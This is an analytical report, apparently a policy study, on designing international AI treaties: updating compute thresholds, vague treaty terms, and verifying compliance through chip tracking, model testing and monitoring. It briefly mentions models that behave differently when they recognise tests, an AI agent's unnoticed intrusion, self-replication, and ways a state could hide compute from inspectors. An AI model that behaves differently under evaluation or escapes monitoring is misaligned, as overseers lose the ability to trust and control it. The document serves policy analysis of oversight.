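The parties first changed the schedules after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The schedules did not list Novichok agents, although a chemist from the Soviet programme had published structures for them in 2008. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents in October 2018, and the council recommended this in January 2019. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the attack, objected. In November 2019 the parties adopted a revised version by consensus, along with a Russian proposal for further entries, and both took effect in June 2020. Russia's objection delayed the change and probably helped Russia win concessions, but it could not by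 itself defeat the proposal.

The delay mattered little for the ban itself, because the convention prohibits any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, listed or not. Novichok attacks were already illegal, and only the rules on declarations and routine inspections needed updating. An AI treaty that banned only training above a compute threshold would lack this protection. Over 20 months, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall about 6-fold at the slower central rate and 20-fold at the faster one. Drafters could allow for this by setting the limit that much lower from the start, but this would also ban many models that were still safe.

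The Montreal Protocol is a better model for changing a numerical limit. Its parties can tighten the limits on any substance the treaty already controls, and the change binds even those who voted against it. In practice they have made these changes by consensus, perhaps partly because a government that holds out knows it could be outvoted. The 14 months for the HCFC change included six months' notice before the meeting and a similar wait afterwards. An AI treaty could shorten both periods to weeks, because a company can stop a training run within a day, while factories need time to replace equipment.

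Adding a new substance is much slower because it requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Governments first proposed adding HFCs, another group of refrigerants, in 2009, but didn't agree until 2016, and the amendment took effect in 2019. In an AI treaty, lowering a compute limit would resemble an adjustment, while covering a new technique would be more like adding a substance. The treaty would therefore need broad definitions from the start or a quick way to add techniques.

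The shipping procedure is reasonably fast, but it would suit AI badly because it lets a state that objects exempt itself. Other countries can tolerate one shipping nation applying an old rule, at least for a while. If the United States or China opted out of a lower compute limit, the other would have little reason to observe it.

Panels can detect changes in AI progress faster than diplomats can respond to them. In simulations, a method from Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months when the data were moderately noisy. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of runs where the pace had not changed, so a panel would have to check each warning before governments acted on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is reviewed every five years, which would be far too slow for a compute limit, and Scher and colleagues point out that states have never formally amended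 it. Their draft sets a three-year interval, but if efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would still fall 27-fold between conferences, so they leave threshold changes to a faster procedure.

### Proposals for AI thresholds

Early proposals for AI treaties mostly relied on frequent meetings to keep definitions current. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal for a yearly review in Geneva and another for revising thresholds every couple of months. The proposed initial thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take more than eight years to improve that much, so the initial threshold could matter as much as the procedure for changing it.

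Their own proposal would make a badly chosen threshold less harmful. Models above the threshold would need audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Drafters could then set the threshold low without banning every model above it. However, the institutes would have to judge what counts as unacceptable, so part of the definition problem would move from the treaty to them.

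Scher and colleagues propose the fastest procedure for updating limits. Their draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². The head of a technical body could change either number immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The body would also test newly trained models to see whether the limits were still low enough. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, so that the limits don't become outdated as quickly.

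They chose a low limit partly to leave room for such progress. Nobody knows where danger begins, but suppose it is at 10²⁶ operations with today's methods. A limit of 10²⁴ would then leave a 100-fold margin, which would last about 4.2 years if methods improved 3-fold a year and 2.6 years if they improved 6-fold. Even a procedure as slow as the one for Novichok agents would finish in that time, provided no sudden jump used up the margin.

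Two papers from later in 2026 question whether the margin would last. Barnett argues that AI systems able to do AI research would make limits on human researchers much less effective. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an industry in which total compute doubles every six months and better AI systems speed up research. In this model, full-speed development takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the paper's capability scale and about three months to cover the second. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements, but if they are roughly right, a yearly review could miss the most dangerous period entirely.

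### Would states sign terms that others can rewrite?

A government that accepts a limit of 10²⁵ operations may worry that an international body will later lower it to 10²³. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) sees a similar problem with letting an expert council decide when to relax a limit. A government might disagree with the council about the risks, see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty, and be less willing to join. American statements against centralised international control suggest that the United States would strongly share these concerns.

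The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, as does nearly every other country, so the objection is wrong as a general claim about treaties. The power they accepted was narrow because technical bodies advise and the parties keep control of the decision. The parties can use the quick procedures only for limited kinds of change, and a dissatisfied government can withdraw.

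The objection is stronger for AI because the numerical limit is most of what governments would be agreeing to. Adding Novichok agents to a schedule placed almost no burden on most governments. Lowering a compute limit tenfold could stop a country's largest technology companies from training their next products, so no government would regard it as a technical detail.

The vetoes that Scher and colleagues propose would reassure Washington and Beijing, but they would also let either of them block a lower limit that the evidence supported. Other countries would have much more reason to object, because amendments under the draft take effect once the Executive Council agrees, and France or India could be bound by changes on which it had no vote. Leaving would be hard too, since a departing state must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. It could still face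 sabotage or military action if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Finke would leave more power with governments. Restrictions would last five years while a new organisation worked out when to relax them, but the parties would have to agree to its conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This addresses the fear of outside control, but the treaty might expire just as AI became more dangerous.

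Drafters could also borrow from the original Montreal Protocol, whose text included a timetable of future cuts. An AI treaty could lower its compute limit by a factor of 3 every year unless the parties voted to hold it steady. Governments would know most of what they were accepting before they signed, and a technical body would need emergency powers only for sudden technical advances. The timetable might be too fast or too slow, but the parties could correct it by a vote like the one for ozone adjustments. The leading AI powers have not yet begun to negotiate a treaty that contains a threshold, so it is unknown whether they would accept such terms.

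## Treaties that left central terms undefined

Governments have often signed binding treaties without agreeing on what the most important terms meant. Diplomats call it constructive ambiguity when negotiators deliberately choose wording vague enough for parties who disagree to accept. An AI treaty could do the same, for example by banning "unacceptable" uses now and leaving a later meeting to decide which uses those are. Whether that would work depends on what each government stands to lose from the later decision.

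### How the method works

Negotiators usually resort to constructive ambiguity when two sides disagree on one point but would both rather have a text than none. In November 1967, after the Six-Day War, the UN Security Council wanted Israel to leave land it had captured. Egypt and Jordan insisted on all of it, while Israel wanted to keep some. Resolution 242, drafted by Britain, called for withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with neither "all" nor "the" before "territories". Israel could read this as some of the territories and the Arab governments as all of them, and each side defended the text at home on its own reading.

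When a treaty leaves a term undefined, a court, a conference of the parties, or the parties themselves can settle its meaning later. The parties can do this through their agreed practice after signing, which international law treats as evidence of what a treaty means. If nobody settles the meaning, each party keeps its own reading. No body with authority over both sides has ever settled the meaning of UN Security Council Resolution 242, and governments still argue about it nearly sixty years later.

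A government that signs an unclear text is betting on the later decision. Let *G* be what it gains, compared with having no treaty, if the later reading suits it, *L* what it loses if the reading goes the other way, and *p* the chance of the good outcome. Signing beats refusing if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a government gains 4 from a good reading and loses 1 from a bad one, it can sensibly sign when the chance of a good reading is above 20%. If it loses 16 from a bad one, that chance must be above 80%. When two sides want opposite readings, their actual chances add up to 100%, so both can sensibly sign if the loss is 1. If the loss is 16, both would sign only if at least one was overestimating its chances. A government can reduce the loss, *L*, by keeping a veto over the later decision or a right to leave.

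### "Dangerous" interference with the climate

The 1992 UN climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It doesn't define "dangerous" and adds only that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should not be threatened and economic development should be able to continue.

Negotiators had less trouble with the word "dangerous" in the climate convention than with a numerical target. The European Community wanted industrialised countries to commit to holding their carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States refused any binding target. The proposed target was easy to define, and governments could measure emissions from fuel reasonably well. As a compromise, one paragraph of Article 4 mentions the end of the decade and the next mentions 1990 levels, so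 no sentence sets both a level and a date. The United States then ratified the convention within months. It could accept "dangerous" because the conference of the parties works by consensus, so no one could later impose a number on it.

The numbers came slowly:

| Year | Agreement | Number | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Industrialised countries' emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–12 | Binding target for each of them |
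| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | Warming below 2°C | Political; the conference only "took note" of it |
| 2010 | Cancún Agreements | Warming below 2°C | Conference decision |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | Treaty, but each country chooses its own cuts |

It took 18 years for the conference to adopt a temperature limit, and carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 356 to 390 parts per million in that time. Better science would not have closed the gap by itself. The UN's climate panel wrote in 2001 that deciding what is dangerous involves value judgements, and a limit of 2°C looks different from an atoll than from Moscow. Even the 2°C limit does not fix the concentration that the convention asks for. If each doubling of carbon dioxide from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million eventually warms the planet by *S* degrees, then 2°C corresponds to

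280 × 2^(2/*S*)

parts per million. That is about 440 if *S* is 3, but the panel's likely range for *S*, 2.5 to 4, gives anything from roughly 490 down to 400.

Governments resisted each step that would have bound them. Before the Kyoto talks ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any deal that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The final session in Paris stalled because one clause said that rich countries "shall" lead with economy-wide emission cuts, and the Americans had expected "should". Everyone understood both words, but "shall" would have created a duty that might have needed the Senate's approval, so the organisers changed it.

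### Space without a boundary

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or elsewhere in space. It does not define where space begins. A UN committee has discussed the question since the 1960s. In 1979 the Soviet Union proposed a boundary at 100 or 110 kilometres, while the United States has long argued that no boundary is needed.

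The ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit hardly depends on where space begins. Most proposed boundaries lie between 80 and 110 kilometres, and a satellite in a circular orbit much below 150 kilometres falls back to Earth very quickly. A bomb that stays in orbit is therefore in space under any of these definitions. Long-range missiles rise above 1,000 kilometres but fall back without going into orbit, so both superpowers could keep them.

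The two governments also gave up little by agreeing not to put bombs in orbit. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at intervals, and it costs more and is harder to control than a missile in a silo. Both governments had already told the UN in 1963 that they did not intend to put such weapons in orbit. They accepted a treaty that provides for visits to bases on the Moon but gives nobody a right to inspect satellites.

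The Outer Space Treaty's undefined phrase "place in orbit" was difficult to apply to a system the Soviet Union tested in the late 1960s, which would send a warhead part of the way round the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in November 1967 that this did not break the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear warheads. The United States could have argued for a stricter reading but chose not to. When the two countries later wanted to ban such systems, they wrote a specific clause into the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force.

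### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The clearest case of constructive ambiguity in AI is the 2024 Framework Convention, negotiated at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its definition of AI was not the main problem. The drafters adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), they wanted the wording to be legally precise but also "sufficiently abstract and flexible" to remain valid as technology changes, and states may add detail in their own law.

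The duties give governments much more discretion. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Existing laws can meet this requirement, and so can guidance without legal force. Some duties apply only when a system "significantly" affects human rights or has "substantially informed" a decision, and each party judges for itself when those conditions are met.

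Article 16 is the closest the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence comes to a red line. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe explains that each party determines which uses are incompatible and whether they call for a ban. Two neighbouring governments could therefore assess live facial recognition in the street and both comply with the article, even if one allowed it and the other banned it.

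An earlier draft, published in December 2023, required parties to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban, although the whole article was still in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed (Council of Europe, 2023). The drafters later weakened this duty, but not to fix an unclear term, since "incompatible" is equally vague in both versions. The December draft also left open whether parties must "ensure" or only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Negotiators chose "seek to ensure", to be applied "as appropriate for the context", even though this disclosure rule is the easiest of the proposed red lines to define.

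The convention defines its exemptions much more clearly than its duties. It excludes national defence entirely. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though other international law still governs these. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A military cyber agent and most laboratory work on self-improving models would therefore fall outside the convention. For companies not acting for a public authority, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary.

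ENSURED (2025), a European research project that interviewed people involved in the talks, explains why the main negotiators accepted this. The United States said from the start that it could take on binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress had given the government little authority to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported this position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, but it could give way because the AI Act would bind firms in the EU anyway. Civil-society groups asked for explicit prohibitions and lost to governments that preferred a text many states could join. Companies sent noticeably fewer people to the meetings after a July 2023 draft because they had concluded that the treaty would put few new burdens on them. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a summary of the same study, judges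 that the compromises made the treaty more adaptable and easier to join but will probably make it less effective.

Parties have begun to specify how they will cover companies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Norway will apply the convention's principles to private actors and that the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

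The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. Because of a waiting period, even four more ratifications in December 2026 would not bring it into force before April 2027.

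Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Signatories get credit for supporting it before they have to change much at home. Ratification takes time, but Jimoh also sees a more political reason for caution. Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will start interpreting it and may build up common expectations. If that is what holds governments back, they are happy with the vague terms and wary of anyone who might make them precise. The delay alone doesn't prove this, though. The Council's convention on cybercrime also required five ratifications and took about two years and seven months to enter into force, and it later attracted more than seventy parties.

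### Terrorism and cloning

India proposed a comprehensive UN convention on terrorism in 1996, and negotiations on a draft began in 2000. Negotiators largely settled the core offence within a few years, although people often say that the convention failed because nobody could define terrorism. The offence was unlawfully and intentionally killing or seriously injuring people, or causing serious damage to property, to intimidate a population or compel a government to act.

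Negotiations on the UN's draft Comprehensive Convention on International Terrorism stalled over whom to exclude. One text exempted the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict, which the laws of war already govern. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted to exempt "the parties" to a conflict and to mention foreign occupation, which could protect irregular fighters as well as soldiers. Governments understood the difference, and many had the Palestinians in mind.

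The wording already existed in other treaties. A 1997 convention on terrorist bombings exempts "armed forces" in much the same terms. A 1999 convention on financing terrorism, which nearly every state has joined, contains a general description of a terrorist act. Egypt, Jordan and Syria joined it but declared that they did not regard struggle against foreign occupation as terrorism. Several Western governments objected to these declarations.

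In 2007 the coordinator of the talks on a terrorism treaty offered ambiguous wording that would have left the hardest cases to the laws of war, but it never won general agreement, and the talks were still stalled in 2026. The draft would oblige a state to prosecute suspects or extradite them, so a foreign court could decide whether a government's soldiers or allies were terrorists. In the earlier formula, *L* was large for both sides. The Security Council avoided the problem in 2001 by ordering all states to make terrorism a serious crime without defining it. Each government then used its own definition, and some used it against political opponents.

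The cloning talks broke down over an even simpler distinction. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but scientists could use the same first step to make cloned embryos for research without implanting them in a womb. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted to ban both uses, while Britain, Belgium and others wanted to leave research to national law. A ban on implanting a cloned embryo would have been about as clear as a treaty clause can be, but supporters of the wider ban rejected it because it would have seemed to accept the research.

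In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone work on a treaty against human cloning. In March 2005 the General Assembly abandoned the treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that sees no such conflict in cloning embryos for research can read this wording as allowing it, yet Britain, which permitted such research, voted against the declaration.

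The Council of Europe, a smaller group of states, had already agreed on a protocol in 1998. It bans creating a human being genetically identical to another, but leaves national law to define "human being". The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean someone who has been born, which kept embryo research outside the ban. Leaving the term undefined worked because states that disagreed about embryos could still carry out the part of the ban they agreed on. At the UN, supporters of a total ban did not want a treaty that let other states clone embryos for research.

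### General duties and specific bans

Unclear wording was not the real obstacle in either failure. The successes are weaker evidence, because governments accepted vague words where little was at stake for them and insisted on clear ones where they wanted to keep their freedom to act, as with the defence exemption in the AI convention. Vague terms could still be harmful in a ban on something a government values.

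An undefined term can work in a general duty because parties can carry one out to different degrees. A country that cuts emissions by 10% has done something useful, even if others think it should have cut 30%. Under a ban, each party has to decide whether a particular act is allowed. If two rivals decide differently, each may continue its own program while accusing the other of a breach, and neither gets the restraint it signed for. An AI treaty that banned "uncontrolled" cyber agents would have this problem, because each government would consider its own agents controlled.

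A treaty can leave a word undefined if the act it bans doesn't depend on that word. The ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit, for example, doesn't depend on where space begins. Similarly, a treaty could define "artificial intelligence" as loosely as the Council of Europe did and still ban a system from copying itself to outside computers without a named person's approval. Drafters can also record what they mean by vague words in a side document, as they did for the 1977 convention on environmental warfare.

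For most of the other red lines, a framework convention with a general duty to prevent unacceptable AI risks would be easier to sign than a list of bans. The convention would need a body that could turn that duty into specific limits in much less than the 18 years the climate talks took. The United States would probably object to that body, as it has to other forms of international control.

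## What checking compliance with an AI ban would require

To check compliance with most AI red lines, inspectors would need to know where the relevant chips are, what they are running, what the resulting models can do and how people use them. They would also need to resolve any suspected violation in time to act. Some of this work requires only inspectors and records, but other parts need devices that nobody has built or tests that nobody knows how to design.

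Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out the options in detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research institute RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed. They cover only activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and they make the demanding assumption that a government may order its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers to cheat together.

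They divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing work happened as described, that this work complied with the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A government that wants to cheat will choose the task at which inspectors are worst, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Several methods can cover the same task, however. If method *j* catches a violation at task *i* with probability *pᵢⱼ*, and the methods fail independently, the chance of catching a well-informed cheat is the lowest value, across the four tasks, of

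1 − (1 − *pᵢ₁*)(1 − *pᵢ₂*)…(1 − *pᵢₙ*).

Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. But if only one of them works against hidden data centres, violators will hide their data centres, and the figure will fall to 50%.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of methods for checking compliance. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They conclude that states could eventually be confident of each other's compliance, but that cheats could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

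### Finding the chips

Most verification proposals start with hardware because AI chips are easier to track than the other inputs to AI. Algorithms and data take up very little space, and electricity has too many other uses.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how exact the rules would have to be. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for training above 10²², and forbid further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. Developers had published many of them, so a treaty could not recall those but could restrict large modifications.

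Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because few companies can make AI chips.

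The limit of 16 chips fits the training limits. If *N* chips can each perform *f* operations per second, and a developer manages to use a fraction *u* of that capacity, a training run of *C* operations takes

*T* = *C* / (*N f u*)

seconds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format, and Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses half of this. Sixteen chips would then need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table extends the calculation to larger hidden clusters and adds the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. The second column gives the draft treaty's rough judgments of how hard each size is to find.

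| H100 chips | How hard to find | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

These times are rough estimates, because large clusters often run less efficiently than assumed here. Still, a state could break the draft's limit in under two weeks with 1,000 chips that inspectors might never find. To break a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a year, it would need more than 3,000 chips. A lower limit leaves a larger safety margin but is harder to police, because a state can break it with fewer chips.

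Intelligence agencies can find the biggest data centres from their buildings and power use, and many are already publicly known. To find smaller ones, domestic authorities would have to go through chip sales records, question technicians and investigate smuggling while foreign inspectors watched. But a government that wanted a secret project could sabotage the search on its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's lead author, calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

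Baker and colleagues point out that a state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and someone there could reveal it. They also suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, although this would be harder for chips that companies have already sold.

Locating AI chips and moving them into declared buildings needs little new technology. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, though moving scattered chips would take longer and might require new construction.

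### Checking what the chips run

A data centre can look the same from outside whether it is training a banned model or running a permitted one. Its power use may indicate whether the chips are training a model or running one, but is too imprecise to identify the kind of model.

Chips could keep a signed record of their own work, including the code and data that produced each model. This relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Inspectors would get the clearest possible view, but they would have to trust hardware that the inspected state controls and may have designed.

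Hardware security features have a discouraging record. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies for 2024. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could attach separate devices instead of relying on the chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so analysts could look for work the owner had not declared. But tapping all of that data would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced equipment around the chips. Power meters and similar sensors would be simpler to fit, but inspectors would learn less from them.

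Suppose a company declares that one of its data centres spent March training a particular model. Inspectors repeat random segments of the training on a separate computer that both sides guard. If they get roughly the same results, the company probably did the work it claimed. They then compare the total computing power this work needed with the amount they estimate from the data centre's electricity meters. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of that estimate, the company has to explain the other 20%.

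Because no sensor is perfectly accurate, inspectors could miss small amounts of undeclared computing. With a 5% margin of error, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about two and a half days. Reaching 10²⁶ at that rate would take nearly eight months, which gives inspectors more chances to notice. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. To keep that share small, states might need one device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

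A company might also fake records of a training run that never took place. Researchers have proposed tests for such fakes, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting them as an open problem. Another open problem is how to prove from network data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues for how long secure features inside chips would take to develop. The report estimated two to five years for features that a competent state could not secretly defeat, and only months for weaker versions. By November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they still expected the stronger features to take another two to five years. The features would then have to be installed. Aarne and colleagues thought that producing new chips with them might take four years, while Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could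 adapt existing chips in one or two, provided governments already knew where those chips were. Developing the features and adapting existing chips would therefore take three to seven years from late 2025.

In the meantime, the draft treaty would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for every training run between the two limits. The inspectors would see all the training code and data under supervision, but could not take storage devices out of the building. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but this depends on a level of access that neither the US nor China has offered.

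### Judging what a model can do

To check compliance with a ban on capabilities, inspectors would have to test the model, because they could not tell whether it can help someone make a weapon even if they knew everything about its training run.

The developer could load the model onto the jointly guarded computer, which would run the tests and release only a pass or fail. This would hide the weights from the inspectors and the questions from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features used in that trial would withstand a determined government, but better hardware could address that.

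Interpreting the results is harder. A model that guides a tester through a cyberattack can clearly do so, but a model's failure does not prove that it can't. The tester may have asked the wrong questions, or someone may later get better results by adding tools or a little extra training. Scher states that nobody can currently put an upper bound on a model's abilities. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

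Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Finke describes a similar trade-off in deciding when to relax a limit, because the conditions that are easiest to verify tend to be poor measures of the actual risk.

Inspectors could check whether new models became much more capable despite the treaty's limits on compute and research, which might mean somebody was breaking the rules. However, researchers cannot yet predict how a given amount of compute and data will affect a model's abilities, so it would be hard to say how much improvement was suspicious. A surprisingly high test score could justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

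Rules on training data, such as a ban on using the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, may be hard to check fully. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe could confirm that 90% of a large model's training data complied, but not necessarily all of it. A state that wanted to train the model on these sequences could hide them in the other 10%.

### Watching how people use a model

People can use a legal model for a banned purpose, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A government could therefore conduct a covert cyber or propaganda operation on hardware too small to be listed in any of the proposed registers.

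At known data centres, software could screen users' requests and the model's answers for banned activity, as many AI companies already do on their own services. Scher expects that adding another banned subject would be fairly easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every relevant chip would be very difficult. Users can also disguise their requests.

Inspectors can test a public chatbot without anyone's permission, which should catch many that pose as humans. But they would not be able to see military systems or systems used only inside a company. A dishonest provider might also recognise the inspectors from their questions or internet addresses and give them better answers than it gives everyone else.

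Containing a model might be more practical than reading everything it writes. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure chips or network taps could confirm that every copy of a model stays encrypted and runs only on approved hardware. If the hardware proved secure, this would be a fairly direct check on self-replication.

Developers can miss what their systems do. OpenAI did not learn until August 2026 that one of its agents had carried out an intrusion in June. Foreign inspectors would normally have less access than the developer, so they could not count on finding out sooner.

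Monitoring is even less useful for promises about the future. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Inspectors might confirm that it is not doing so now, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about the consequences that restrain it today, such as damage to its reputation. Its leaders, or their intentions, could also change.

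Patell and Guest consider two ways to make the promise more believable. A government can send costly signals, for example by committing itself publicly so that it will be worse off if it breaks its word. It can also take steps, which they call foreclosure guarantees, that would make the threat very hard or impossible to carry out later.

They find that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will acquire such power. Restraint is more feasible if rivals doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, or that the United States would use one to destroy them. Partial reassurance might then be enough to keep rivals from attacking first, even if no inspector could verify a promise of restraint.

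### Restrictions on research

The draft treaty restricts research as well as compute. Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce these restrictions, from search warrants and sting operations to AI tools that review a laboratory's code.

Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites a 2025 analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. The draft treaty would not require their owners to declare them, since its limit is 16 H100s.

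Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Inspectors could review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still make a discovery, but using it on a monitored cluster would risk exposure. Inspectors would miss training runs on a large cluster that was itself secret.

People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of *n* insiders independently has a chance *r* of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does so is

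1 − (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*.

With *r* at 1%, this comes to 94% for a team the size of GPT-4's, but only 18% for a team of 20. The real chance for a secret project would probably be lower, because a government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely. Rewards for whistleblowers could raise it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

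Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the research. Once they can do it without human experts, a secret project will need little more than chips and will have fewer employees who might report it.

Governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews and signed statements from several employees fairly quickly. Automated code review needs more work, because inspectors would have to ensure that it runs every time and that nobody can trick the reviewing model. One advantage of AI reviewers is that an inspector could wipe their memory of trade secrets afterwards. Scher acknowledges that this monitoring of researchers could also help a government suppress legitimate science or political opponents.

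### Resolving suspicions in time

Most warning signs, such as an unexplained rise in power use or a missing crate of chips, would be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification and then carry out a focused investigation. If doubts remained, the inspectors could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster, or partial penalties.

Inspectors would often have to investigate false alarms. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. If an AI agency monitored 700 data centres and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, it would have to investigate seven false alarms a month on average. If it ignored most alarms, it might miss a real violation, and if it shut down a data centre each time, governments would soon lose patience.

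Checking compliance would also require working out who was responsible for a violation, because a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose that host governments report violations on their own territory. A government that failed to report a violation it could reasonably have detected would come under suspicion itself.

How long inspectors have to catch a violation depends on how the state cheats. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, according to Finke. The fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, allows 12 months. A state that had to build a new site might give its rivals months of warning, but one that misused an existing cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could pass the draft treaty's limit in little more than a day.

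The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. That would be quick enough to interrupt a long training run, but a short one could finish before they arrived. For short runs, the chips would have to block unapproved work automatically. Baker and colleagues discuss chips and servers that would do this, and warn that whoever controlled the approvals could abuse them to shut down a rival's computers. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

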